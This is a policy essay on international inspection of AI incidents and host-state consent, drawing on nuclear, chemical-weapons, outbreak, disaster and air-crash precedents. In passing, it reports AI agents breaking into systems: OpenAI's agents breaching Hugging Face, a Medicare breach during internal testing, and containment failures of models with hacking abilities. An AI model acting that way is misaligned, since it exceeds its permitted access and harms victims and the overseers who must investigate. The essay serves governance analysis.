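A host can revoke a one-off invitation without any formality, as the International Court of Justice found when it considered the Ugandan troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Suppose the United States invited a team to San Francisco to examine the records of the Medicare breach, then told it to leave on the third day. The team would have to stop work, but its interviews from the first two days would remain lawful and usable. The UN's model status agreement for peacekeepers stays in force until the last peacekeeper has left, and their immunity for official acts continues after that. An AI team would need the same protection,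 or a developer could sue its analysts once the team's permission ended.

Delay is harder to deal with than refusal because a host can give a plausible reason for each postponement. The terms of reference should set a date after which further delay counts as refusal. That date should fall well before the developer's logs are due for deletion.

Leaving a treaty ends the duty to admit new inspections, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Leaving can also bring older inspection agreements back into force. Iran's inspection agreement with the IAEA, published as *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), lasts only as long as Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It suspends Iran's earlier inspection agreements rather than ending them, so those would presumably apply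 again if Iran left. Countries that export AI chips could similarly sell them under separate inspection agreements that would stay in force if the buyer left an AI treaty.

### North Korea: two expulsions

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its inspection agreement took effect in 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In December 2002, North Korea cut the agency's seals at the Yongbyon nuclear site and told the inspectors there to leave immediately. The IAEA (2002) announced that they would leave on 31 December. After they left, the agency no longer monitored the country's declared nuclear material.

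On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea had already given notice in March 1993 and suspended it after 89 days. It now claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The International Peace Institute (2010) noted that NPT members still had to settle the country's status and whether the exit rules were adequate. An AI treaty could prevent this manoeuvre by requiring a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

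The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions only after the country tested a weapon in October 2006.

Inspectors returned in 2007 under a diplomatic deal. On 14 April 2009 North Korea expelled them for a second time, telling them it was ending all cooperation and would reactivate its facilities, according to the IAEA (2009). The inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras the next day, and left the country on 16 April. North Korea tested another nuclear weapon in May.

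The IAEA has monitored North Korea from outside the country ever since. In August 2026 it reported that North Korea had built a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium). The agency identified the building by comparing satellite images with state media photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). It would have known much less about what was inside if North Korea had not chosen to publish the photographs. In April, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that estimates put North Korea's production at a few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026).

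### Iran: staying in the treaty without admitting inspectors

Iran has obstructed inspectors and ended most of their access while remaining in the NPT. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Some of the agency's cameras kept recording until 2022, but Iran never handed over the recordings.

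In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors, removing about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Grossi acknowledged in the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that the inspection agreement formally permitted the withdrawal, but said it directly and severely affected the agency's work.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and later withdrew its staff for their safety, so Iran did not create the first gap in access. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards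 Agreement* (2026) records the reply of its director general, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). The next day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium. The resolution prompted Iran to cancel the 72-day-old Cairo agreement, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

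The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In early June the IAEA visited the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, but it had no access to Iran's other declared facilities. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

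The agency's latest report, dated 13 November, describes visits only to Bushehr, in September and October. The Iranian news site Tabnak published the text in Persian. Inspectors cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is now, or whether Iran still has all of it. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%, a short technical step from 60%.

Iran argues that the attacks and the threat of more have made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Even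 a government with nothing to hide might hesitate to help countries that had just bombed it find its uranium.

A host that declared its data centres under MIRI's November 2025 draft AI treaty, which allows military force as a last resort, could also fear that its declaration would become a list of targets. Treaty members could reduce that fear by promising never to attack a declared site while inspectors have access to it.

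### Syria: naming the attacker from outside

In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The organisation's existing fact-finding mission could establish only whether someone had used them. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. Syria rejected the decision that created it and refused its head a visa.

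The team worked from abroad. Its January 2023 report on the April 2018 attack on Douma, near Damascus, drew on statements from 66 witnesses, data on 70 samples, satellite images and expert modelling of how the gas had spread. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town, killing 43 people. By then it had blamed the air force for five attacks.

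However, some of this evidence existed only because Syria had cooperated earlier. In 2018 it had admitted the fact-finding mission to Douma, which collected samples there. In an earlier case involving the nerve agent sarin, investigators could draw on what the OPCW had learned about Syria's stockpile while overseeing its removal in 2014. A host that had never admitted anyone would have been much harder to investigate.

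In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, but the Assad government still did not admit the team. Cooperation improved only after that government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus two months later, and his staff have since collected documents and interviewed people connected with the old weapons programme.

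The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, while Assad's government had declared 27. Outside investigators had attributed particular attacks but could not establish the programme's size. The same would probably be true of AI. Records on a victim's server might show which agent broke in, but not how many similar agents the developer was running.

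### Mali: six months to leave

In March 2022 Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura, according to UN human rights investigators. Mali did not let the investigators visit the village, so they relied on more than 150 interviews and on satellite images. When the UN published their findings in May 2023, Mali accused the investigators of espionage for obtaining the images without its permission.

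On 16 June Mali's foreign minister told the Security Council that UN peacekeepers, who had arrived in 2013, should leave without delay. The Moura report was probably not the only reason. The government and the mission had argued for years over security and freedom of movement, and Mali had turned to Russian mercenaries for help.

The Security Council ended the mission's mandate on 30 June and gave the peacekeepers until 31 December to leave. Although the Council can impose a mission, peacekeepers who need the host's permission for every flight and convoy cannot do much against its will. During the withdrawal, Malian authorities held up convoys meant to collect equipment from northern bases, and peacekeepers destroyed vehicles and supplies they could not take with them. In August Russia vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on Mali, which also ended the work of the experts who monitored them.

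The terms for an AI inspection or incident-response team should let it send copies of lawfully collected evidence out of the country as it works, so that it loses little evidence if the host tells it to leave.

### What a team can learn without entry

| Source | Use in these cases | AI equivalent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New buildings at Yongbyon, vehicles outside tunnels in Iran | Heat and cooling equipment at data centres | Well for finding large sites, badly for finding out what a model did |
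| Samples held elsewhere | Soil, blood and munition fragments from Syria | Logs on the victim's server or at a network company | Well for a break-in, badly for secret training |
| Witnesses | Survivors from Douma and Moura | Current and former employees | Potentially very well, if any come forward |
| Material the host publishes | Photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit | Released model weights and safety reports | Useful, but the host or developer chooses what to release |

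In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic in commercial satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. Analysts who measured a data centre's heat or power use would have a similar problem. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising for finding hidden data centres, but warn that an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

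Logs held outside the host country would be the most useful source after an incident. Companies other than the victim may also hold records of the same traffic. If an agent runs in a data centre outside the developer's home country, the government of that country can order the data centre's operator to preserve its records, even if the home government objects. These records would still not include the agent's instructions and reasoning.

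Witnesses could fill some of that gap, since AI engineers change jobs often and many know colleagues at rival companies. Rewards can encourage them to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people who had reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million. Inspectors should probably leave rewards to governments and keep some distance from such offers. In November 2026, when the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the offer might tempt IAEA staff to spy for Washington. Grossi had to write to Iran with assurances about confidential information.

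### What a refusal proves

A refusal is evidence of a violation, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 hosts receive a request and 100 of them have committed a violation, so each host has a 10% chance of being a violator before it answers. If 80% of violators and 20% of innocent hosts refuse, the refusals come from 80 violators and 180 innocent hosts. A host that refuses then has an 80/260, or about 31%, chance of being a violator.

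If 60% of innocent hosts refuse because they want to protect their secrets, the refusing hosts include 540 innocent ones and 80 violators. The chance that a refusing host is guilty is then 80/620, or 13%, barely above the 10% that the team started with.

| Illustrative case | Violators who refuse (of 100) | Innocent hosts who refuse (of 900) | Chance that a refusing host is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
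| Most innocent hosts agree | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Most innocent hosts protect their secrets | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| Managed access satisfies nearly all innocent hosts | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| The same, but more violators risk a visit | 40 | 45 | 47% |

This is a strong argument for managed access. If its rules are good enough that only 5% of innocent hosts still refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 64%. Innocent governments also benefit, because they can clear themselves without giving away a developer's model.

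Once a refusal looks this suspicious, some violators will let the team in and try to hide the evidence, as the last row assumes. The remaining refusals are then weaker evidence of a violation to other states, but 60 violators have now admitted inspectors, who have a chance to catch them.

The chance of a violation after a refusal also depends on other evidence. If satellite images and a former employee's account had already raised that chance to 50%, a refusal would raise it to 80% under the first set of assumptions and 57% under the second. A team should therefore gather what evidence it can from outside before it asks to enter.

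It should also start with a request that a host would struggle to justify refusing, such as preserving logs or letting someone count chips. The IAEA took a similar approach in February 2026, when it wanted to examine the design of a new Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan, whose exact location it did not know. It offered to do so at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Iran's safety argument was weaker against a meeting there than against a visit to a bombed site, although Tehran was hardly safe either. Iran had not arranged the meeting when the war resumed ten days after the offer.

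A refusal can be suspicious without proving a violation. The IAEA says it cannot verify that Iran has not diverted uranium to weapons, which is different from saying that Iran has diverted it. Under Iran's inspection agreement, that inability to verify is enough for the agency's board to report the country to the Security Council. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule. A developer whose training runs nobody can check would then face consequences for the lack of access, and other states would not have to prove what it had trained.

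### Pressure after a refusal

The sending body can publish a finding that the host has not cooperated. This takes few resources and would be easy to apply to AI, since customers and investors may care about the finding even if the host government does not. The inspectors should describe exactly what they asked for and what the host offered in response. Otherwise the host can claim they demanded its most sensitive secrets.

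Referral to the Security Council has a mixed record. After the IAEA reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The Arms Control Association considers action on the current referral of Iran unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. For AI, this route is almost useless against the United States and China because each can veto Council action, although the two might agree to act against a smaller host.

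Governments disagree about whether such pressure makes hosts more cooperative. Iran ended the Cairo agreement after the board's resolution of November 2025, and by mid-November 2026 it had not reopened any site beyond Bushehr in response to the board's September referral. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral risked politicising a technical matter. The referral's sponsors argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the board had given Iran extra time for more than a year without getting better cooperation. Both complaints seem fair. The wars make it impossible to isolate the effect of the votes, but there is little sign that either patience or pressure restored access.

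Trade measures could work better for AI than in the nuclear cases, at least against countries that depend on imported chips. Scher and colleagues list export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans among the ways to enforce their proposed agreement. Against an American developer, other countries would do better to restrict the company's products in their own markets, as the EU can under its AI Act. A company that loses European customers has a reason to lobby the US government for permission to admit the team. But a country may need the product more than the developer needs that country's market.

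### Safeguards to agree beforehand

The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal gives other states time to respond, but a similar period for AI would also leave time for large training runs. In the earlier example of a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a data centre using all of its 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days, so it could complete three such runs in three months. A year's notice would allow even more training without inspection if the host could stop inspections on the first day. Inspections and limits on training should therefore continue until the notice expires, and the host should shut down its largest clusters early in the period, while inspectors can still confirm it.

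Iran kept the IAEA's camera recordings on its own territory, so it could withhold them. Syria kept the two cylinders from Douma in its custody, moved them without the OPCW's permission, and reported in 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them. An AI developer's evidence would be easier to protect, because a trustee in another country could hold an encrypted copy of the logs. A hash of the logs would not be enough, because it can't be used to recover a deleted file.

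The host and the developer would want assurance that the trustee could not read all the logs on its own. One solution is to divide the decryption key among the host, the sending body and the trustee, so that any two of them can open the logs but none can do so alone. The host could not then block access by itself. It would still have to permit the export of the encrypted logs in advance, and would probably refuse to include model weights.

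Remote sensors and cameras can send data to inspectors after they have left, but only while the host supplies power and a connection. North Korea had the IAEA's cameras switched off within a day of announcing in 2009 that it would stop cooperating with the agency, and Iran removed 27 of them in June 2022. The main benefit of a remote link is that inspectors notice immediately when it fails. A treaty could give the host 24 hours to explain and repair a break, then treat continued silence as a refusal. Remote monitoring would work for measurements such as the network traffic between groups of chips, but it would reveal little about why an AI agent attacked a website.

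Under the "snapback" rule in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could therefore block the sanctions with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the move invalid. An AI treaty could similarly require exporters to stop supplying chips to a host that refuses inspectors, unless treaty members vote to let the supply continue.

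US law generally requires nuclear supply agreements to let the United States demand the return of material and equipment if the buyer ends its IAEA inspection agreement. Suppliers of AI chips and cloud computing could write similar terms into their contracts. Recovering thousands of chips from an unwilling country would be difficult, but a cloud company can cut off rented computing power within minutes.

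An automatic penalty should also end automatically. The return of UN sanctions did not get inspectors back into Iran's damaged sites. A host that expects a penalty to continue whatever it does has no reason to let inspectors back in. If a host loses its chip imports for refusing a team, the imports should resume as soon as the team has the access it asked for, even if the inspectors have not yet reported their findings.

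## Is a team that needs the host's permission legitimate?

Host consent makes a mission lawful but not necessarily legitimate. A mission is legitimate if the people affected by its findings have good reason to accept them. For an AI team, those people include the host government, the developer, and victims in other countries who had no say in what the team examined. A government that helped plan the inspection of its own leading company might think the report is fair, while the country that the company's AI agent attacked considers it a whitewash.

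### The case for consent

The UN Charter treats member states as equals, so Tuvalu has the same right as the United States to decide who does official work on its territory. This right matters most to weak countries. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto an inspection it doesn't want, but a small state has little protection except the rule that foreign teams need its consent. Under MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, every country except the United States and China would lose that protection.

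In 1949 the International Court of Justice upheld the rule even against a country that had suffered a serious wrong. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The court held Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. But it found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel. The judges thought that a right to intervene in this way would in practice belong only to the most powerful states.

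But the affected state is sovereign too, and in AI it will often be the weaker party. The court partly addressed this by holding that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, and that a victim state that cannot reach the evidence may rely more freely on circumstantial proof. An AI agreement could adopt the same compromise. If the host refused a team, the affected state could make its case from its own server logs, and the host would have to produce the developer's records to rebut it.

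Consent can also bring practical cooperation. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it needed the company's help when the first set of transcripts proved too narrow. A team that entered against everyone's wishes might reach the machines but lack the passwords. However, hosts that consent are often the ones that would have cooperated anyway, so a successful visit does not prove that consent caused the success. Inspections can also last without a right to refuse. American inspectors worked beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years under a treaty that gave Moscow no such right.

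The best-supported argument is that a host finds it harder to dismiss a team it has agreed to. After 43 students disappeared in the Mexican city of Iguala in September 2014, the government, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and representatives of the families signed an agreement to bring in five foreign experts. A year later, the experts rejected the prosecutors' account that a gang had burned all the bodies at a rubbish dump. The government could hardly accuse them of meddling, and a later Mexican government abandoned the official version.

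Consent did not protect the experts for long. The government let their mandate end in 2016, with the case unsolved. Some of them returned under the next president but left again in 2023, saying that the armed forces were withholding information. But the victims' side had also signed the agreement, and AI missions could copy that feature. If Australia had to sign the terms of reference for a mission to San Francisco, it could object to a narrow scope before the work began.

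### The case against relying on consent

A host that can refuse a team can also bargain over when it arrives, who serves on it, what it examines and what it publishes. Influence over the report does the most harm, because readers may never learn that the host persuaded the team to drop a paragraph, whereas they can treat findings with caution if they know the team arrived five months late or lost its best analyst to the host's objection. This influence is also the easiest to remove, since the team can write its report after going home. The host could still correct errors and ask for redactions on agreed grounds, as long as the team could publish a list of what the host had refused or removed.

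A bigger problem is that the most suspect hosts are the most likely to refuse. In the earlier illustration, 100 of 1,000 hosts have committed a violation, and 80% of violators and 20% of innocent hosts refuse a visit. The team then visits 740 hosts, of which 20 are violators. Even if it caught all 20, it would find violations at only 2.7% of the hosts it visited, when the true rate is 10%. A sending body that published only the results of its visits would make AI development look much safer than it is, so it should publish refusals as well.

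A government's consent is also weak evidence of what its people want, and even weaker evidence of what people elsewhere want. The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that state consent cannot by itself make a global institution legitimate, partly because many governments do not represent their citizens and weak states often have little real choice. They would also ask whether the institution avoids serious injustice, follows its own rules and does better than the feasible alternatives.

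A consent-based team looks better when compared with the alternatives. After the Medicare breach, the alternative was a briefing from OpenAI. A team with access to the agent's logs would have been better, even if OpenAI and Washington had limited what it could ask. A binding mandate does not guarantee legitimacy either. The UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had one from the Security Council, but the spying scandal still discredited their commission.

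### Two governments with most of the vetoes

In most fields, requiring the host's consent is fairer than it looks because almost any country could be the host. Nearly every state has airports, hospitals and chemical plants, so a government that insists on a right to refuse inspectors knows that its neighbours will have the same right. AI is different because few countries have leading developers. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* reports that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said the most advanced developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China. Most of the UN's other 191 members can expect to be victims of an incident but not to host an investigation into a leading developer.

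Neither the United States nor China has much reason to give up its veto. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States sees no need to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Managed access might answer part of China's objection, since a team investigating an incident rarely needs a copy of the weights, but it would not give the United States a reason to join.

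Affected states may also hesitate to ask for an investigation. Wilkinson and colleagues find that middle-sized powers are less keen on strict rules than they were because they worry about losing access to advanced AI. A country whose hospitals rely on American models might decide that an embarrassing investigation is not worth risking that access.

Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026) that only a few AI companies and their host governments can slow the technology down. She thought the UN could at least make sure the rest of the world has a part in the process. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond hosting discussions depends on winning over the US government, and he called that "an extremely uphill task".

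One advantage of this concentration is that an agreement needs only two governments to change their minds. Both countries are also potential victims. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, the United States was both the host and the affected state. If a Chinese agent shut down an American hospital, the US government would want the access it now refuses to others.

### What governments proposed in 2026

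AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Governments' positions there differed a lot in tone, but all would leave the host's veto in place.

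The United States was the most direct. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme of control". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he argued that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people. On this view, a mission to California needs only Washington's and the company's approval. Kratsios's appeal to democracy is reasonable for products Americans use at home, but much weaker for an agent that crosses a border, because Australians cannot vote for Congress and their parliament cannot compel the developer to release its records. His position still allows a one-off invitation, and three days later the United States agreed to set up the incident channel with China.

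China sounds more open, and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) says it does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In September its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and wanted technology giants to accept "regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (dpa-AFX). But in November he said China opposes using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs, as *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (Xinhua, 2026) reports. A state affected by a foreign AI agent could cite that principle, and so could Beijing if it wanted to refuse foreign inspectors. China therefore seems to assume that each host will decide whether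 to admit a team, even one organised by the UN.

China has also promoted a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. The aims reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are broad, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and do not include inspection. Since the United States is unlikely to join, the organisation could at most help a team enter its own members' territory. That would still be useful if China were willing to be the first to admit one.

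Russia told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue must be between governments and be based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. France, which had called the meeting, wanted common rules within the UN. Such rules could cover the developers that matter most only if the two main host states agreed.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards for advanced AI, and Britain will make the subject the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 works by consensus, so the plan needs American and Chinese consent from the start. Britain is also an awkward broker, because its own testers need Washington's goodwill. But it is a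 host state too, with Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, and could issue a standing invitation for an international team to visit DeepMind there. That would show other governments how such a visit works. Google would have to agree, and US export rules might still limit what the team could see.

### What developers and scientists proposed

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also addressed the Security Council. Altman asked for common standards, fast systems to report and classify AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats. Amodei wanted governments to agree on narrow bans, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess advanced models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

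Reporting requires only the developer's consent, or a national law that overrides its refusal. Amodei's verification systems would go further by requiring host governments to open their companies to foreign checks. Neither man is reported to have asked for a right of entry. The most useful idea for an affected state came from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who suggested making developers share full records of what their agents did. With those records, Australia could have answered most of its questions without sending anyone to California. It would still have needed the United States to pass a law requiring developers to share them, or at least not to block the transfer.

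Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a more concrete institution in July. Independent technical experts would run it, leading AI companies would fund it, and developers would submit models for up to 30 days of review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Altman and Elon Musk reacted warmly, so developers might consent. Hassabis also wants the US government's backing and suggested that the government help launch the body (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

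His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers. It can discipline them because US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises its work. A similar body for AI would get its authority from the US government, even if its staff were international. A review before release would also miss incidents during internal tests, such as the Medicare breach.

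In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want developers to keep models with hacking abilities off the internet by default. They also propose an international body, set up "in consultation with governments", to standardise ways of containing models that need more access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public.

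The scientists' registry would need governments to make reporting compulsory, but the scientists do not ask for inspectors, and no host would have to admit a foreign official. This makes the registry one of the easier proposals to accept, but it also means the registry would contain whatever developers chose to write. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. That view gives little reason to oppose the registry, since engineers also learn from records of failures.

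Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, wants the UN to have technical staff who can examine the work of AI laboratories. He would start with a small permanent evaluation unit and invite developers to offer it the same voluntary agreements they have with Britain and the United States. He argues that developers might accept because a UN evaluation would earn them trust in countries that do not trust the American or British government. But developers who want that trust could also prefer an undemanding evaluator. Even if developers agreed, the host government could still interrupt access, as the US government did to Britain in September.

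Accascina points out that an international nuclear inspectorate also looked impossible in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union dominated the technology, yet the IAEA existed four years later. This precedent suggests that an AI inspectorate could be created, but not that it would get access to the most powerful countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which facilities to open to inspectors. An AI agency with similar rules might inspect data centres in Brazil but not the leading American and Chinese developers.

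### Outbreaks: access at short notice

Other fields have looked for ways to keep host consent while making it harder to abuse. An ambitious recent attempt came from an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, which reviewed the response to COVID-19. In May 2021, six weeks after the report on the Wuhan visit, the panel proposed that WHO be given the power to investigate dangerous pathogens in any country. WHO would get access to relevant sites and samples at short notice, and its experts would have standing multi-entry visas. It could also publish information about an outbreak without asking the government first.

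In January 2022 the United States proposed a milder version as an amendment to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks. The amendment would have given a country 48 hours to accept or reject an offer of help from WHO. It would also have required the country to explain a refusal and to make reasonable efforts to give experts access to the relevant sites.

WHO's members left these rules out of the amendments they adopted in 2024. A country can still decline WHO's offer, although WHO can then share what it knows with other governments if the risk is serious enough. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 also gives WHO no right of entry and no standing visas, and it specifies that WHO cannot dictate national laws or policies. By then the United States had changed its position. It rejected even the weaker amendments in July 2025, partly on grounds of sovereignty, and left WHO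 in January 2026.

This history is discouraging for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis can break a deadlock if governments have suitable texts ready, and they treat the response to COVID-19 as a warning. Governments refused the panel's proposal even though it was ready while people were still dying in large numbers, so an incident on the scale of the Medicare breach is unlikely to persuade them.

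Standing visas are the part most worth saving. The United States could issue them to everyone on an AI roster without promising to admit any mission. It would keep its veto but could no longer use visa processing as an excuse for delay.

### Disasters: no arbitrary refusal

Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government accepted some supplies but kept most foreign aid workers out of the worst-hit area for about three weeks, until the UN secretary-general met the country's leader. The International Law Commission's 2016 draft articles on disasters address this kind of refusal. Under Article 13, outside help requires the consent of the state where the disaster happened, but that state may not withhold consent "arbitrarily". Whenever possible, it must answer offers of help in good time.

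According to the commission's commentary, a refusal is not arbitrary if the state can and will deal with the disaster itself, has already accepted enough help from someone else, or is turning down an offer that does not respect humanitarian principles such as neutrality. If none of these reasons applies and no other help is available, there is a strong inference that the refusal is arbitrary.

For AI, the rule would have to protect people outside the host's territory as well as those within it. A host could refuse a team if it had begun a credible investigation of its own and was sharing the evidence, if the affected state had a suitable alternative, or if team members had conflicts of interest. It could not refuse merely because the findings might embarrass a national champion. It could limit access to protect trade secrets, but could not refuse access entirely if managed access would protect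 them. Under this rule, Washington could probably delay British tests of new models for a few weeks, but not indefinitely, so that it could test them first.

However, nobody has authority to decide which refusals are arbitrary. The articles create no court to do this, and helpers may not enter without consent even when a refusal is clearly arbitrary. An AI agreement could have a small panel that neither side controls decide within two or three days. If the panel ruled against the host, the penalty the parties had agreed could apply.

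In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to conclude a binding treaty on disasters by the end of 2027. Some governments have criticised the limit on refusals as an intrusion on their sovereignty, so negotiators might drop it. If states reject the limit when their own citizens are at risk, they are unlikely to accept a similar one for AI teams for the benefit of foreigners.

### Air accidents: a seat for the affected state

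Aviation has the most practical arrangement. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist in Sydney who signed the October letter, compared the proposed body's work to the way investigators study plane crashes so that the whole industry can learn, according to Arab48's report on the letter (2026). He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting identical regulations.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains the rules for investigating plane crashes in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, but it cannot keep everyone else out. Investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents, while separate proceedings deal with blame and liability.

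| Country | Rights under Annex 13 | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the accident happened | Leads the investigation, or delegates it to another country | Disputed: where the victim's server is, or where the agent ran |
| Where the aircraft's designer or manufacturer is based | A representative who can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and join discussions of the causes | The developer's home country |
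| Where the aircraft is registered or its operator is based | The same | The country of the company that deployed the agent |
| Whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | An expert who can visit the site, follow progress, see facts cleared for release and receive the final report | Other countries with victims |

Countries with full rights also receive the draft report and have 60 days to comment. The lead investigator must either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if those countries wish, attach the comments to it. Any state that has relevant information must give it to the investigating country when asked.

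Each country's rights would depend largely on where an AI incident legally happens. If the Medicare breach counted as happening in Australia, where the server was, Australia would lead the investigation and the United States would have to pass on any relevant information it had. If it counted as happening in California, where OpenAI ran the test, the United States would lead and Australia might get only the limited rights of a country with victims. An AI agreement could avoid a dispute over location by giving the affected state full rights in either case.

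The limited rights can achieve little, as a 2020 case in Iran showed. On 8 January, Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, including 85 citizens and permanent residents of Canada. Iran led the investigation into its own military's act. Experts in France could not read the flight recorders until July. Canada had no automatic right to full participation, and its safety board complained that the final report did not properly explain why Iran had fired.

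Ukraine took a better course in 2014, after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over its territory. Most of the 298 people killed were Dutch, and within days Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands. A host that wanted other countries to believe the findings about its own AI company could also hand the investigation to another country.

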